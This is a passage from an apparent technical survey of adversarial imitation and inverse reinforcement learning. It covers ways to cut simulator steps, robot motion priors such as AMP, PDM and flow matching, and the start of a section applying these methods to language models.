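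1. During a warm-up, it cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward.
2. It then repeatedly picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, asks for a demonstration there and updates its estimate.

Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert maximizes reward plus entropy. They prove that, after the warm-up, the loss in the worst environment of the set is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations from the same set cannot reduce. This term accounts for anything that affects behavior in the new environment but is not revealed by any training environment.

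One experiment used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, or from a single environment in that set. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "even" sets, the training environments all differed from each other about equally, while in the "uneven" sets some were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest.

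| Method | Training environments | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | Chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, with warm-up | Chosen by the learner | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioral cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With a single training environment, IRL transferred worse than a cloned policy, even though it could compute a new policy for each test environment. Learning a reward helped only when the demonstrations came from several environments. On the even sets, most of the gain came from using several environments, and actively choosing them added little.

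Active choice mattered more in a set of 100 random mazes. Without the warm-up, it reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally rewarding.

The version without a warm-up performed best in the mazes and on the uneven sets, but the proofs cover only the version with a warm-up. Villin and colleagues tested their method in small environments where they could compute everything exactly, and did not compare it with AIRL. The method also has to find a separate optimal policy for each environment, which takes a lot of computation when the set is large.

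## Starting from the expert's states to save simulator steps

Choosing teaching environments carefully reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but adversarial methods already need few demonstrations. They need far more environment steps. GAIL took 25 million steps to learn HalfCheetah from about 200 recorded actions, partly because every rollout began at the start state and the learner had to discover good behavior from there. Since the demonstrations already show which states good behavior reaches, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, save steps by starting many of the learner's rollouts in states the expert visited.

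### A tree with a million leaves

Swamy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tree. The learner starts at the top and chooses a branch at every step until it reaches a leaf. The expert always goes left. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else.

With two branches per step and a depth of 20, the tree has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, leaves. A learner that starts at the top gets no hint of where the reward is until it reaches the right leaf. Trying every leaf takes about a million rollouts of 20 steps each, or about 21 million environment steps. At a depth of 40, it would take about 44 trillion steps.

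IRL may have to repeat this search because the reward keeps changing. In a version of the tree from *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), the guessed reward is 1 at both the expert's leaf and some other leaf, for example because of how the reward network was initialized. When the stray reward is on a different leaf in a later guess, the learner has to search again.

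Swamy and colleagues prove that in such a tree, standard IRL needs on the order of $|A|^H$ environment steps to get within half of the best possible reward, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Taking small policy steps, as GAIL does, doesn't avoid the search, because the learner still has to find the reward at least once. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) tracks a method of this kind through its first 100,000 steps. The discriminator kept detecting new differences between learner and expert, which repeatedly widened the gap between their rewards.

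The theorem applies to algorithms that don't use the demonstrations while searching for a policy. Behavioral cloning would solve this tree with one demonstration and no simulator, so the task doesn't require IRL. The example only shows how many simulator steps the search needs.

### Working backward from the last step

Now suppose the simulator can place the learner in any state from the demonstration, and the reward is at the expert's leaf. At the expert's last decision, the learner has only two branches to try, and the left one leads to the reward. One step earlier, the learner again tries both branches and then follows the choice it just learned. Working back to the top this way takes 40 short rollouts, or 420 steps in total, compared with 21 million.

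If the reward guess also favors some distant leaf, the learner can ignore it. It only has to do as well as the expert under each guess, even when another policy would do better. Ren and colleagues prove a general form of this result. After $N$ rounds, the average of the learner's policies satisfies

$$\text{shortfall under the true reward} \;\le\; \text{average shortfall under the guesses} + H\,\frac{\text{Reg}(N)}{N}$$

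where each shortfall is measured against the expert. $\text{Reg}(N)$ is the total amount by which the reward guesses fell short of the single guess that would have exposed the learner best, and $\text{Reg}(N)/N$ shrinks toward zero as the rounds continue.

The first algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP), applies the backward method to general tasks:

1. It begins with the last step of the task.
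2. It resets the learner to states the expert visited at that step, takes a random action in each, and follows the policies already learned for later steps.
3. It chooses the policy for that step that comes closest to the expert under the least favorable reward.
4. It moves one step earlier and returns to step 2.

MMDP produces a separate policy for every step, so a 1,000-step run needs 1,000 policies. The second algorithm, no-regret moment matching (NRMM), learns a single policy and is essentially GAIL with resets to expert states. For each rollout, it picks a time at random, resets to a state the expert visited at that time, takes a random action and follows the current policy to the end. It then improves the policy using all the samples collected so far.

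For either algorithm, the number of environment steps per iteration is at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^3\,|A|^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|\,|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

This is enough to bring the training error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the algorithm chooses among $|\Pi|$ policies and $|\mathcal{F}|$ rewards. With everything else fixed, doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by eight. Doubling the depth of the tree from 20 to 40 multiplies the number of leaves by a million.

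### Errors that resets can hide

Expert resets have a price. If the average training error is $\bar\epsilon$, both algorithms guarantee only that

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \bar\epsilon H^2$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. This is the same quadratic growth that behavioral cloning suffers from, and Swamy and colleagues show that it can really happen. Take a task of 100 steps in which the learner has a 10% chance of falling off a cliff on the first step and makes no other mistakes. Resets spread the training evenly over all 100 steps, so the average training error is only 0.1%. But every real run begins at the cliff, and the learner loses 10 steps on average, which is $0.001 \times 100^2$. If all the training rollouts had started there too, the 10% would have been obvious.

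The quadratic error term also makes the bound on simulator steps very loose. To guarantee half the reward in the tree of depth 20, $\epsilon$ must be 0.00125. Even without the logarithm, and taking the unstated constant as 1, the formula gives 20 billion steps per iteration, far more than trying every leaf would take. The theorem is useful for predicting how the number of steps grows with the horizon, but not for estimating the number itself.

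Cloning has the same worst case as resetting to the expert's states and needs no simulator, so resets need some other advantage to be worth using. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows. The learner earns reward for staying in the top two, and the expert stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step has a 10% chance of slipping down a row, with no way back. A clone copies the expert's straight move on the first step and loses the reward for 9.9 of 100 steps on average. MMDP tries out the first move with the later policies already in place, so its rollouts include the slips. It learns to move up first, and a slip then only takes it to the middle row, where it still earns reward.

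### FILTER

The practical algorithm, FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets), starts each rollout from an expert state with probability $\alpha$ and from the normal start otherwise. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives NRMM, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary adversarial IRL. The loss is at most the smaller of $\bar\epsilon H^2$ and $\bar\epsilon_{RL} H$, where $\bar\epsilon_{RL}$ is the average error per step on runs from the normal start. However, there is no proof that training on a mixture makes either error small, so the polynomial step bound does not carry over to FILTER.

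Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on three simulated bodies (Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah) and on two large mazes that a four-legged ant had to cross. They used 25 demonstrations for each of the three bodies. Cloning can match the expert with that much data, so they made these tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. The baseline was a much-improved version of GAIL. With ten training runs per method, FILTER found strong policies significantly faster than the baseline on four of the five tasks.

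The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.5 for the three bodies and 1 for the mazes. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a walking learner can easily get from its starting position to the expert's states by speeding up and then matching the gait, while exploration is the main difficulty in a maze. They recommend a higher $\alpha$ for tasks that are harder to explore.

On the three bodies, policy training took 1 million environment steps in rounds of 5,000. Each round also used four complete rollouts, of up to 1,000 steps each, to train the discriminator. These add as many as 4,000 steps per round, which are not counted in the published learning curves. The baseline used the same extra rollouts, so the comparison is fair, but the total number of environment steps could be up to 80% higher than the curves show.

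FILTER needs a simulator that can be reset to the expert's states, whereas GAIL only needs rollouts from the start state. Many simulators can be reset this way, but a physical robot usually can't. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning a backflip, since nobody can place it in midair halfway through the movement.

Resetting the simulator to chosen states also helps when the reward is known. Mehra (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, combined arbitrary resets with a few demonstrations in ordinary reinforcement learning. Choosing start states by their safety, estimated from episode length, significantly sped up learning on a task with sparse rewards.

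### Expert states the learner cannot reach

The results for expert resets assume that the learner can copy the expert. A robot with weaker motors than the demonstrator might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but still be unable to reach that point. Practice from that state is then wasted, or harmful if it changes the policy in states the robot does reach.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*. They cite a lower bound showing that, without further assumptions, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the horizon $H$, even if the learner can query any state-action pair or ask for the expert's value of any action. They then assume that, in the expert's states, the best policy available to the learner improves on its current one almost as much as an unrestricted policy could. Under this assumption,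 they prove that the loss caused by the learner's limitations grows only in proportion to $H$.

Their algorithm, GUITAR, can also reset to states from other data, such as mediocre runs by a robot of the same build. The best reset states are those visited by the best policy the learner could carry out. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but these mediocre runs may cover the states it visits better than the expert's data does. In one test, a barrier blocked the ant from following the expert's path through a maze, and resetting to states the ant could reach worked better than resetting to the expert's states.

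### Reusing old rollouts

Other methods save simulator steps without resets. TRPO, the algorithm inside the original GAIL, learns from each batch of rollouts once and then discards it. Kostrikov and colleagues' discriminator-actor-critic keeps every past step in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. This is called off-policy learning, because most of the data comes from earlier versions of the policy. Each time the algorithm draws an old step, it recalculates the reward with the latest discriminator, so the stored data doesn't go out of date when the reward changes.

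The discriminator also trains on the buffer, so it compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies instead of the current one. Weighting each old step by how likely the current policy is to produce it would correct this, but the weights are hard to estimate and can make training noisy. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that the algorithm still worked well.

With the same four thinned demonstrations per task, discriminator-actor-critic used about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL on average. In one comparison, replacing TRPO with a newer algorithm cut GAIL's steps from 25 million to about 10 million, but discriminator-actor-critic was still about ten times as efficient. It also beat GAIL on every task when both had 1 million steps.

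The same algorithm includes the correction for GAIL's bias toward longer runs. To show how strong the bias is, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5 on Hopper. The learner still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, without using any demonstrations.

The correction adds an extra state, with a learned reward, that each run enters when it ends and never leaves. In the earlier two-room example, a detour earned 2.44 and the expert's direct route 1.78. Suppose the extra state earns 0.69 per step, the reward for behavior equally common in learner and expert. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds 67.9 to the direct route, which reaches the extra state after two steps, and 66.6 to the detour, which reaches it after four. The direct route now earns more in total, 69.7 against 69.0.

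The correction mattered most on tasks that should be finished quickly. In a simulation, people in virtual-reality headsets showed a robot arm how to reach a block or push it next to another. Without the correction, the learner failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while the corrected version learned quickly. AIRL's reward can have the opposite bias. Early in training it is mostly negative, because the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert. The learner may therefore end its runs early to avoid further penalties.

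### Demonstrations in the learner's memory

A replay buffer can hold the expert's steps as well as the learner's. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, fill half of each training batch with steps from the demonstrations, so the learner sees high-reward states without finding them first. Batches containing only expert steps worked worse, because nothing in them lowers the estimated value of bad behavior.

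Their second change concerns how the learner estimates values. Soft actor-critic judges the next state by the action that its current policy would take there. If that policy is still poor, the estimate is too low even along the expert's path. But the demonstration records what the expert did next, so Wu and Choudhury combine the two actions:

$$V(s') = \alpha \log\Big(e^{Q(s',\,a_{\text{expert}})/\alpha} + e^{Q(s',\,a_{\text{policy}})/\alpha}\Big)$$

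Here $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy, not FILTER's reset probability. If $\alpha = 1$ and the expert's action has a value of 5 and the policy's action a value of 2, the estimate is 5.05 instead of about 2.

The table shows how many environment steps, in millions, each version of maximum-entropy IRL took to reach 70% of the expert's score. Each iteration used 5,000 steps to train the policy and another 10,000 to update the reward, and the figures include both. All three versions learned from the same 16 demonstrations per task.

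| Task | Original | Expert steps in the buffer | Expert steps and expert's next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Walker | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Ant | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Adding the expert's steps to the buffer saved almost half the simulator steps on Walker and Ant but very few on HalfCheetah. With both changes, the learner learned 18 times as fast on Hopper and two to three times as fast on the other bodies. The second change didn't always help, though. When Wu and Choudhury added it to one version of f-IRL on Walker, the learner did better on the objective it was trained on but not on the true reward.

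Ren and colleagues worked out when mixing in expert data is theoretically sound. Their algorithm HyPE estimates action values from both learner and expert data, and a second version, HyPER, also learns a dynamics model. Neither needs to reset the simulator to expert states. Their guarantees on environment steps are weaker than those for expert resets, but both algorithms consistently outperformed FILTER, which uses such resets, on simulated control tasks, so large savings in practice don't require reset access.

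### Pessimism about untried actions

A learner that has been shown good states can still search elsewhere. In the tree, even if the reward is high along the left edge and low everywhere else, a standard learner may have to try the other branches before it lowers its estimates of their value. Wu and colleagues avoid this by using pessimistic estimates, which give a low value from the start to any action that never appears in the data. The learner then goes left without visiting the other leaves.

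This pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset and has to avoid overrating actions the data doesn't contain. Wu and colleagues use an offline algorithm for the inner loop but keep collecting rollouts. They use the new data to train the discriminator and to teach the learner how to recover from its own mistakes.

The table gives the number of iterations each method took to reach 90% of the expert's score and stay there for five iterations in a row. All the methods used about 64 demonstrations per task. The counts can't be compared with those of Wu and Choudhury, who used different demonstrations.

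| Inner loop | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic with expert steps in the buffer | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| Advantage-weighted actor-critic | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC (several value estimates) | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

Pessimism usually saved many steps, but the best of the four algorithms varied by task. Conservative Q-learning and advantage-weighted actor-critic beat the baseline on every task, though the latter's gain on Hopper was well within the error margin. The other two were slower than the baseline on HalfCheetah. The table omits cloning, which can be highly competitive with 64 complete demonstrations.

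Two further tests included soft actor-critic with expert steps in the buffer. In a small ant maze, it reached only 21% of the expert's performance, while IRL with conservative Q-learning reached 97% and cloning reached 74%. On HalfCheetah, with a 1% chance of a random action at each step, it reached 100%, compared with 107% for IRL and 78% for cloning. So expert steps in the buffer were enough when the learner mainly had to recover from disturbances, but not when it had to find its way through a maze.

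Like expert resets, pessimism can hurt performance if the learner can't copy the expert. Wu and colleagues point out that such a learner may need to take a different path to the same goal, which pessimism discourages.

### Pretraining the reward as well as the policy

Ho and Ermon suggested in 2016 that GAIL would learn faster if it started from a cloned policy, but Orsini and colleagues found little overall benefit. Xu, Chen and colleagues offered an explanation in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (June 2026). They split the bound on the learner's loss into several parts, two of which depend on where training starts. Policy error is how far the initial policy is from the expert's, and reward error is the error in the initial reward's estimate of the gap between the two policies. Cloning reduces the policy error but not the reward error,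 because the cloned policy still starts training with a random reward.

A clone of the expert can provide a better initial reward without further training. As in AIRL, if the expert maximizes reward plus entropy, the logarithm of its action probability is a shaped version of the true reward. Shaping changes every policy's expected total reward by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between policies, and reward error depends only on those differences. Xu and colleagues' method, CoPT-AIL, therefore clones the expert once, then uses the clone as the initial policy and the logarithm of its action probabilities as the initial reward. In the commuter example, AIRL reaches this reward only at the end of its training.

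A cloned policy can drift off course when it runs, but the reward only has to score one action at a time, so its errors do not build up in the same way. The clone's drift still affects the guarantee. With $N$ demonstrations and $K$ training iterations, the bound on reward error is, up to logarithms, proportional to

$$\frac{C\,|S|\,|A|\,H^2}{KN}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the clone and the expert visit a state. If the clone often ends up somewhere the expert almost never goes, $C$ can be enormous and the bound says little.

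Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks with 10 or 20 demonstrations each. Pretraining only the policy led to learning about as fast as with no pretraining, and it was unstable on two tasks. Pretraining the policy and the reward together was faster and more stable. CoPT-AIL also learned at least as fast as FILTER and HyPE on all eight tasks, and much faster on four. It needs only ordinary rollouts from the start state.

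They also measured the reward error directly on six tasks. On a task where a two-legged body had to run, the error fell from 52.4 with a random reward to 1.5 with the pretrained one, and four other tasks showed the same pattern. The exception was swinging up a pole on a cart, where the error went from 2.7 to −10.8. A negative error means the reward overstates the expert's lead over the clone, which does not raise the bound. This task also had one of the largest gains in speed.

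The comparison with FILTER and HyPE is less controlled than the one between forms of pretraining. CoPT-AIL's policy and reward networks had 1,024 units per layer, compared with 256 for the other two methods, so network size may explain some of the difference. Each result also comes from only three training runs.

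## Adversarial imitation for legged and humanoid robots

Simulators can now produce billions of environment steps overnight for walking robots, so saving steps matters less. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a robot dog for 4 billion steps in 16 hours on one graphics card. At that speed, GAIL's 25 million steps on HalfCheetah would take about six minutes.

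Demonstrations for legged and humanoid robots are usually recordings of a person or an animal. They show how the body moved but not which motor commands would make a robot move the same way, so behavioral cloning has no expert actions to copy.

### Scoring movements instead of actions

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) adapted GAIL to such recordings in a method called adversarial motion priors (AMP), originally used to animate characters in a physics simulator. Its discriminator receives two successive states, $(s, s')$, instead of a state and an action. Two successive states describe a movement whether a muscle, a motor or an animator produced it. The learner still has to find out by trial and error which motor commands produce movements like those in the recordings.

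Engineers must first retarget the recordings, which means converting the person's or animal's joint angles and positions into the robot's. Some of the resulting movements may still be physically impossible for the robot.

The discriminator $D$ learns to output 1 for recorded movements and −1 for the learner's:

$$\min_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[(D(s,s') - 1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(D(s,s') + 1)^2\big]$$

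The learner then receives a style reward:

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\; 1 - \tfrac14 (D(s,s') - 1)^2\big]$$

With an ideal discriminator, a movement that is equally common in the recordings and in the learner's behavior has $D = 0$ and gets a style reward of 0.75. A movement three times as common in the recordings as in the learner's behavior has $D = 0.5$ and gets 0.94, and one that never appears in the recordings gets 0. Unlike GAIL's original reward, the style reward has an upper limit.

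Peng and colleagues also penalized the discriminator for changing its output sharply near the recorded movements. This penalty mattered more than any other component they tested, and performance varied widely without it. The choice of inputs was important too. When the discriminator did not receive joint velocities, a character that was supposed to roll held a fixed pose on the ground.

Like FILTER, AMP also resets the simulator to expert states, starting each run from a random pose in the recordings. On most tasks, the run ends as soon as anything but a foot touches the ground. Because the style reward is never negative, it also encourages the character to stay upright, as GAIL's reward does.

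### Adding a task

GAIL tries to reproduce the expert's whole occupancy measure. AMP adds its style reward to a hand-written reward for a task, such as moving at a commanded speed:

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\, r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{style}}\, r_{\text{style}}$$

The policy that maximizes the sum of the two rewards can do things that no recording shows. With the rewards weighted equally, one character learned from separate recordings of walking and punching to walk up to a target and punch it.

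The recordings still limit what the learner can do. On a task with commanded speeds between 1 and 5 meters per second, a character trained on recordings of walking, jogging and running scored 0.90 out of 1. It scored 0.63 when trained only on running recordings and 0.46 when trained only on walking recordings.

An older approach, motion tracking, rewards a character for matching one recording frame by frame. Tracking was more accurate than AMP on 18 of 20 single movements. On a front flip, AMP's character just shuffled forward to avoid falling. AMP's advantage is that nobody has to decide which recording the character should follow at each moment. AMP's largest dataset had 56 clips totaling 434 seconds.

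### Thousands of robots on one graphics card

Peng and colleagues trained each policy for 100 to 300 million steps, which took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. A graphics card can simulate thousands of robots at once. Escontrela and colleagues simulated 5,280 copies of the A1, a four-legged robot, and updated the policy after every 24 steps per copy. They collected about 70,000 steps per second, roughly a hundred times Peng and colleagues' rate, although the simulators and robot bodies differed. Their training took 4 billion steps, equivalent to 4.2 years of walking.

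The demonstrations were recordings of a German Shepherd, 4.5 seconds in total. Escontrela and colleagues compared AMP with two alternatives, a reward with 13 hand-designed style terms and a task reward alone. The table gives simulation results. Cost of transport is mechanical power divided by weight times speed, so lower is better.

| Style reward | Speed at a command of 0.4 m/s | Speed at a command of 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport at 0.4 m/s | Cost of transport at 1.6 m/s |
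|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 0.36 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Hand-designed | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| None | 0.42 | 1.61 | 14.03 | 5.18 |

AMP's policy used the least energy but walked 5% to 10% too slowly at these two speeds. The policy without a style reward followed the commands well by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. This worked only because the simulated physics was inaccurate, and Escontrela and colleagues judged it too dangerous to try on the real robot.

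### From the simulator to the robot

Simulators only approximate friction, motor response and the forces when a foot lands. Over billions of simulation steps, a learner can come to depend on the errors in these approximations. A style reward discourages some of the resulting behavior, such as vibrating the feet to move, because real dogs don't move that way.

Domain randomization addresses the problem more directly by varying the simulated robots' physical properties, such as friction and mass, so the policy has to work across a range of values. If the real robot's properties fall within those ranges, the policy has already been trained under similar conditions.

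The table compares the A1's ranges with those for two humanoid robots. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the PM01, and *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the Lite_11, a pair of legs with 12 joints.

| Property | A1 | PM01 | Lite_11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static friction | 0.35 to 1.65 | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| Added mass | −1 to 1 kg | Not varied | −2 to 5 kg |
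| Joint stiffness, relative to normal | 0.85 to 1.15 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Delay before an action takes effect | Not varied | 0.02 to 0.08 s | 5 to 10 time steps |
| Horizontal push, maximum change in speed | 1.3 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |

Some mismatches between the simulator and the robot need a different solution. The PM01's real ankle mechanism differs from the simulated one, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the policy's ankle-velocity readings with zeros. The Lite_11 cannot directly measure how fast its body is moving, so Wu and colleagues set that input to zero on the robot and relied on the previous 21 sets of readings to compensate.

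All three groups ran their policies on the real robots without further training. The A1 followed a route with sharp turns and switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 meters per second.

### Training against a robot that follows the recordings

Retargeted recordings often contain feet that slide or sink into the ground. A discriminator can use such flaws to recognize the recordings without learning anything useful about style, so its scores give the learner little guidance.

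In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues addressed this with parallel-policy distribution matching (PDM), which trains two policies together:

1. About half the simulated robots use a tracking policy, which earns reward for following the recordings frame by frame.
2. The other half use a task policy, which never receives the recordings.
3. The discriminator learns to tell the movements of the two groups apart.
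4. The task policy receives its task reward plus a reward for moving like the tracking robots. Both policies then improve, and the cycle repeats.

Both groups obey the same simulated physics, so the discriminator can no longer use physically impossible movements to tell them apart. Only the task policy runs on the real robot.

Without random variation in the tracking robots' actions, the discriminator soon separated the two groups again. When the variation had a standard deviation of 0.05, the discriminator's loss stayed near 0.69, the level of guessing. But the task policy copied the recording most accurately at 0.03, so the setting that made the groups hardest to separate did not produce the best imitation. At 0.1, the tracking policy failed every time.

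Zhang and colleagues compared PDM with AMP on 12 recorded movements, using three simulated bodies and about 2 billion steps per run. They also tested AMP-Rollout, which first trains a tracking policy, then records one of its runs and gives that to AMP in place of the original recording. PDM copied the movements more accurately than AMP in 7 of the 12 cases, and AMP-Rollout in 6. The biggest gains came on cartwheels and kicks, where AMP-Rollout was the most accurate method. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from using physically possible recordings, with or without parallel training.

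### What the PM01 did

The PM01 stands about 1.5 meters tall, weighs 42 kilograms and used 23 joints in these tests. For each skill, Zhang and colleagues trained PDM in 8,192 parallel simulations, which took about 20 hours on one graphics card. Most of the recordings came from LAFAN1, a public motion-capture dataset. Training two policies makes each iteration take up to twice as long.

The real robot walked, crawled, jumped on two legs, climbed stairs without sensing their height and did a forward flip. It got up after being pushed over, although it had trained only to stand up from lying face down. It also climbed a box 0.56 meters high, 40% higher than the one in the recording, though it had trained in simulation on boxes from 0.4 to 0.8 meters high.

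With the same simple task rewards, AMP failed to learn box climbing, recovery or the flip in simulation. In the recovery task, its robot got stuck bent over with its head on the ground. These failures may partly reflect the setup. Zhang and colleagues' own AMP baseline had learned some tasks poorly, so they switched to a well-tuned version for the 12-movement comparison, where PDM's lead was modest.

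In simulated walking, AMP and PDM had the same task reward, with extra terms for style. PDM's cost of transport was about half of AMP's at 0.5 meters per second but only 10% lower at 1.5. The real-robot tests are demonstrations without success rates. *ADP* (2026) compares AMP with a discriminator that uses features of the robot's dynamics. The two are shown side by side on a Unitree G1 humanoid pushed by hand, but this evidence is also qualitative.

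### Five gaits, two without imitation

Wu and colleagues used AMP for three of the Lite_11's five gaits and turned it off for running and jumping. They argue that recordings help with steady, repetitive gaits but would restrain explosive ones. Each maximum step count in the table is the number of parallel simulations times 24 steps per iteration times the maximum number of iterations.

| Gait | AMP | Parallel simulations | Maximum steps | Estimated success rate |
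|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Yes | 4,096 | 3.9 billion | 95% |
| Goose-stepping | Yes | 4,096 | 2.0 billion | 97% |
| Stair climbing | Yes | 4,096 | 3.9 billion | 85% |
| Running | No | 2,048 | 2.0 billion | 96% |
| Jumping | No | 2,048 | 0.5 billion | 83% |

Walking stabilized after about 2,500 iterations, or 250 million steps, well before the limit. The discriminator learned from 200,000 recorded transitions, but its reward could contribute at most 0.06 per step for walking and 0.18 for goose-stepping. In every gait, hand-written terms rewarded the robot for following a preset joint pattern.

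These results show that one training setup can produce five gaits on a real robot, but they don't isolate the effect of AMP. Wu and colleagues state that using AMP for only some gaits worked better than using it for all of them. However, their learning curves compare goose-stepping with AMP to jumping without it, so both the gait and the method differ.

### Collapse onto a few movements

Adversarial training can also produce a policy that uses only a few of the recorded movements. Peng and colleagues warn that AMP may ignore movements that would suit the task better. The discriminator scores each short movement separately, so a learner can earn a good style reward by repeating one convincing gait. PDM reduces the problem, but when learning the flip, its policy still sometimes moved forward instead or skipped key parts of the motion.

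One remedy is to train several discriminators on different recordings. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) switches between them during training according to the robot's state and command. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses four, one for each direction the robot can dodge. Both approaches require someone to divide the recordings into groups, a step AMP was meant to avoid.

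### Replacing the discriminator with a fixed model

Other researchers train a generative model on the recordings first and then leave it unchanged. The style reward no longer comes from a contest with the learner. Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, used flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic samples in small steps. Their flow-matching motion prior, also from November 2026, computes the reward as follows:

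1. It takes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement, $x$, and blends it with noise $\epsilon$ to get $(1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau x$.
2. The fixed model removes the noise in four steps, which produces a similar but more natural movement.
3. The robot earns more reward the closer its own movement is to the corrected one.

The setting $\tau$ controls how much of the robot's movement remains after blending. The model can also use information about the situation, such as where and when a tennis ball will arrive.

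Cheng and colleagues compared this prior with AMP and with the score-matching motion prior (SMP), which uses a fixed diffusion model. They trained policies for a simulated Unitree G1 in 4,096 parallel environments. The table shows how much the robot's movements differ from the recordings, where 1 is the difference between samples of the recordings themselves. All three priors received information about the ball in the tennis task.

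| Prior | Difference, walking to a goal | Difference, tennis | Balls hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 233 | 311 | 8% |
| AMP | 1.9 | 5.6 | 59% |
| AMP, discriminator reused from another task | 316 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SMP | 5.8 | 17.9 | 80% |
| Flow matching | 5.4 | 14.5 | 81% |

AMP stayed closest to the recordings but hit fewer balls. Its discriminator was useless on a new task because it had learned to separate the recordings from one particular policy. The fixed models worked on both walking tasks tested. Information about the ball mattered more than the type of prior, since without that information no prior led to more than 7% of balls being hit.

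*RuN* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fixed model a larger role. The model proposes the robot's next pose, and the policy learns only a correction to that pose. Training took about eight hours on one graphics card, and a real G1 then moved smoothly from standing to running at 2.5 meters per second. In simulation, RuN's difference from human motion was 0.88, compared with 1.19 for a policy that tracked a generative model's output and 2.82 for AMP. AMP came last among the priors here, although it stayed closest to the recordings in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. The studies used different tasks and measures, and each trained its own version of AMP, so neither ranking is likely to hold everywhere.

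A fixed model does not prevent collapse either. The real G1 returned tennis balls with both forehands and backhands, but some simulated policies used the forehand almost every time. The corrected movement starts from what the robot is already doing, so a robot that swings a forehand tends to receive a better forehand to copy. The average imbalance, measured from 0 (equal skill at both strokes) to 1 (only one stroke), was 0.24 when the blend kept 20% of the robot's movement and 0.73 when it kept 80%.

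## Adversarial imitation for language models

Like the motion recordings used for robots, demonstrations for language models often show a result but not how to produce it. For example, a dataset may pair each math problem with its answer but leave out the reasoning. Since 2025, several research groups have used adversarial imitation to train models on such data. The model works out its own reasoning by trial and error, and a critic compares its answers with the expert's.

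### Text as a simulator

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and each action appends one token. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

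The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so the learner knows the dynamics exactly and nothing is left to chance. A program can restore any earlier state by copying the text up to that point. Writing a response therefore comes with every form of simulator access, from rollouts to a fully known model. (A model that talks with people or runs software also depends on what they send back.)

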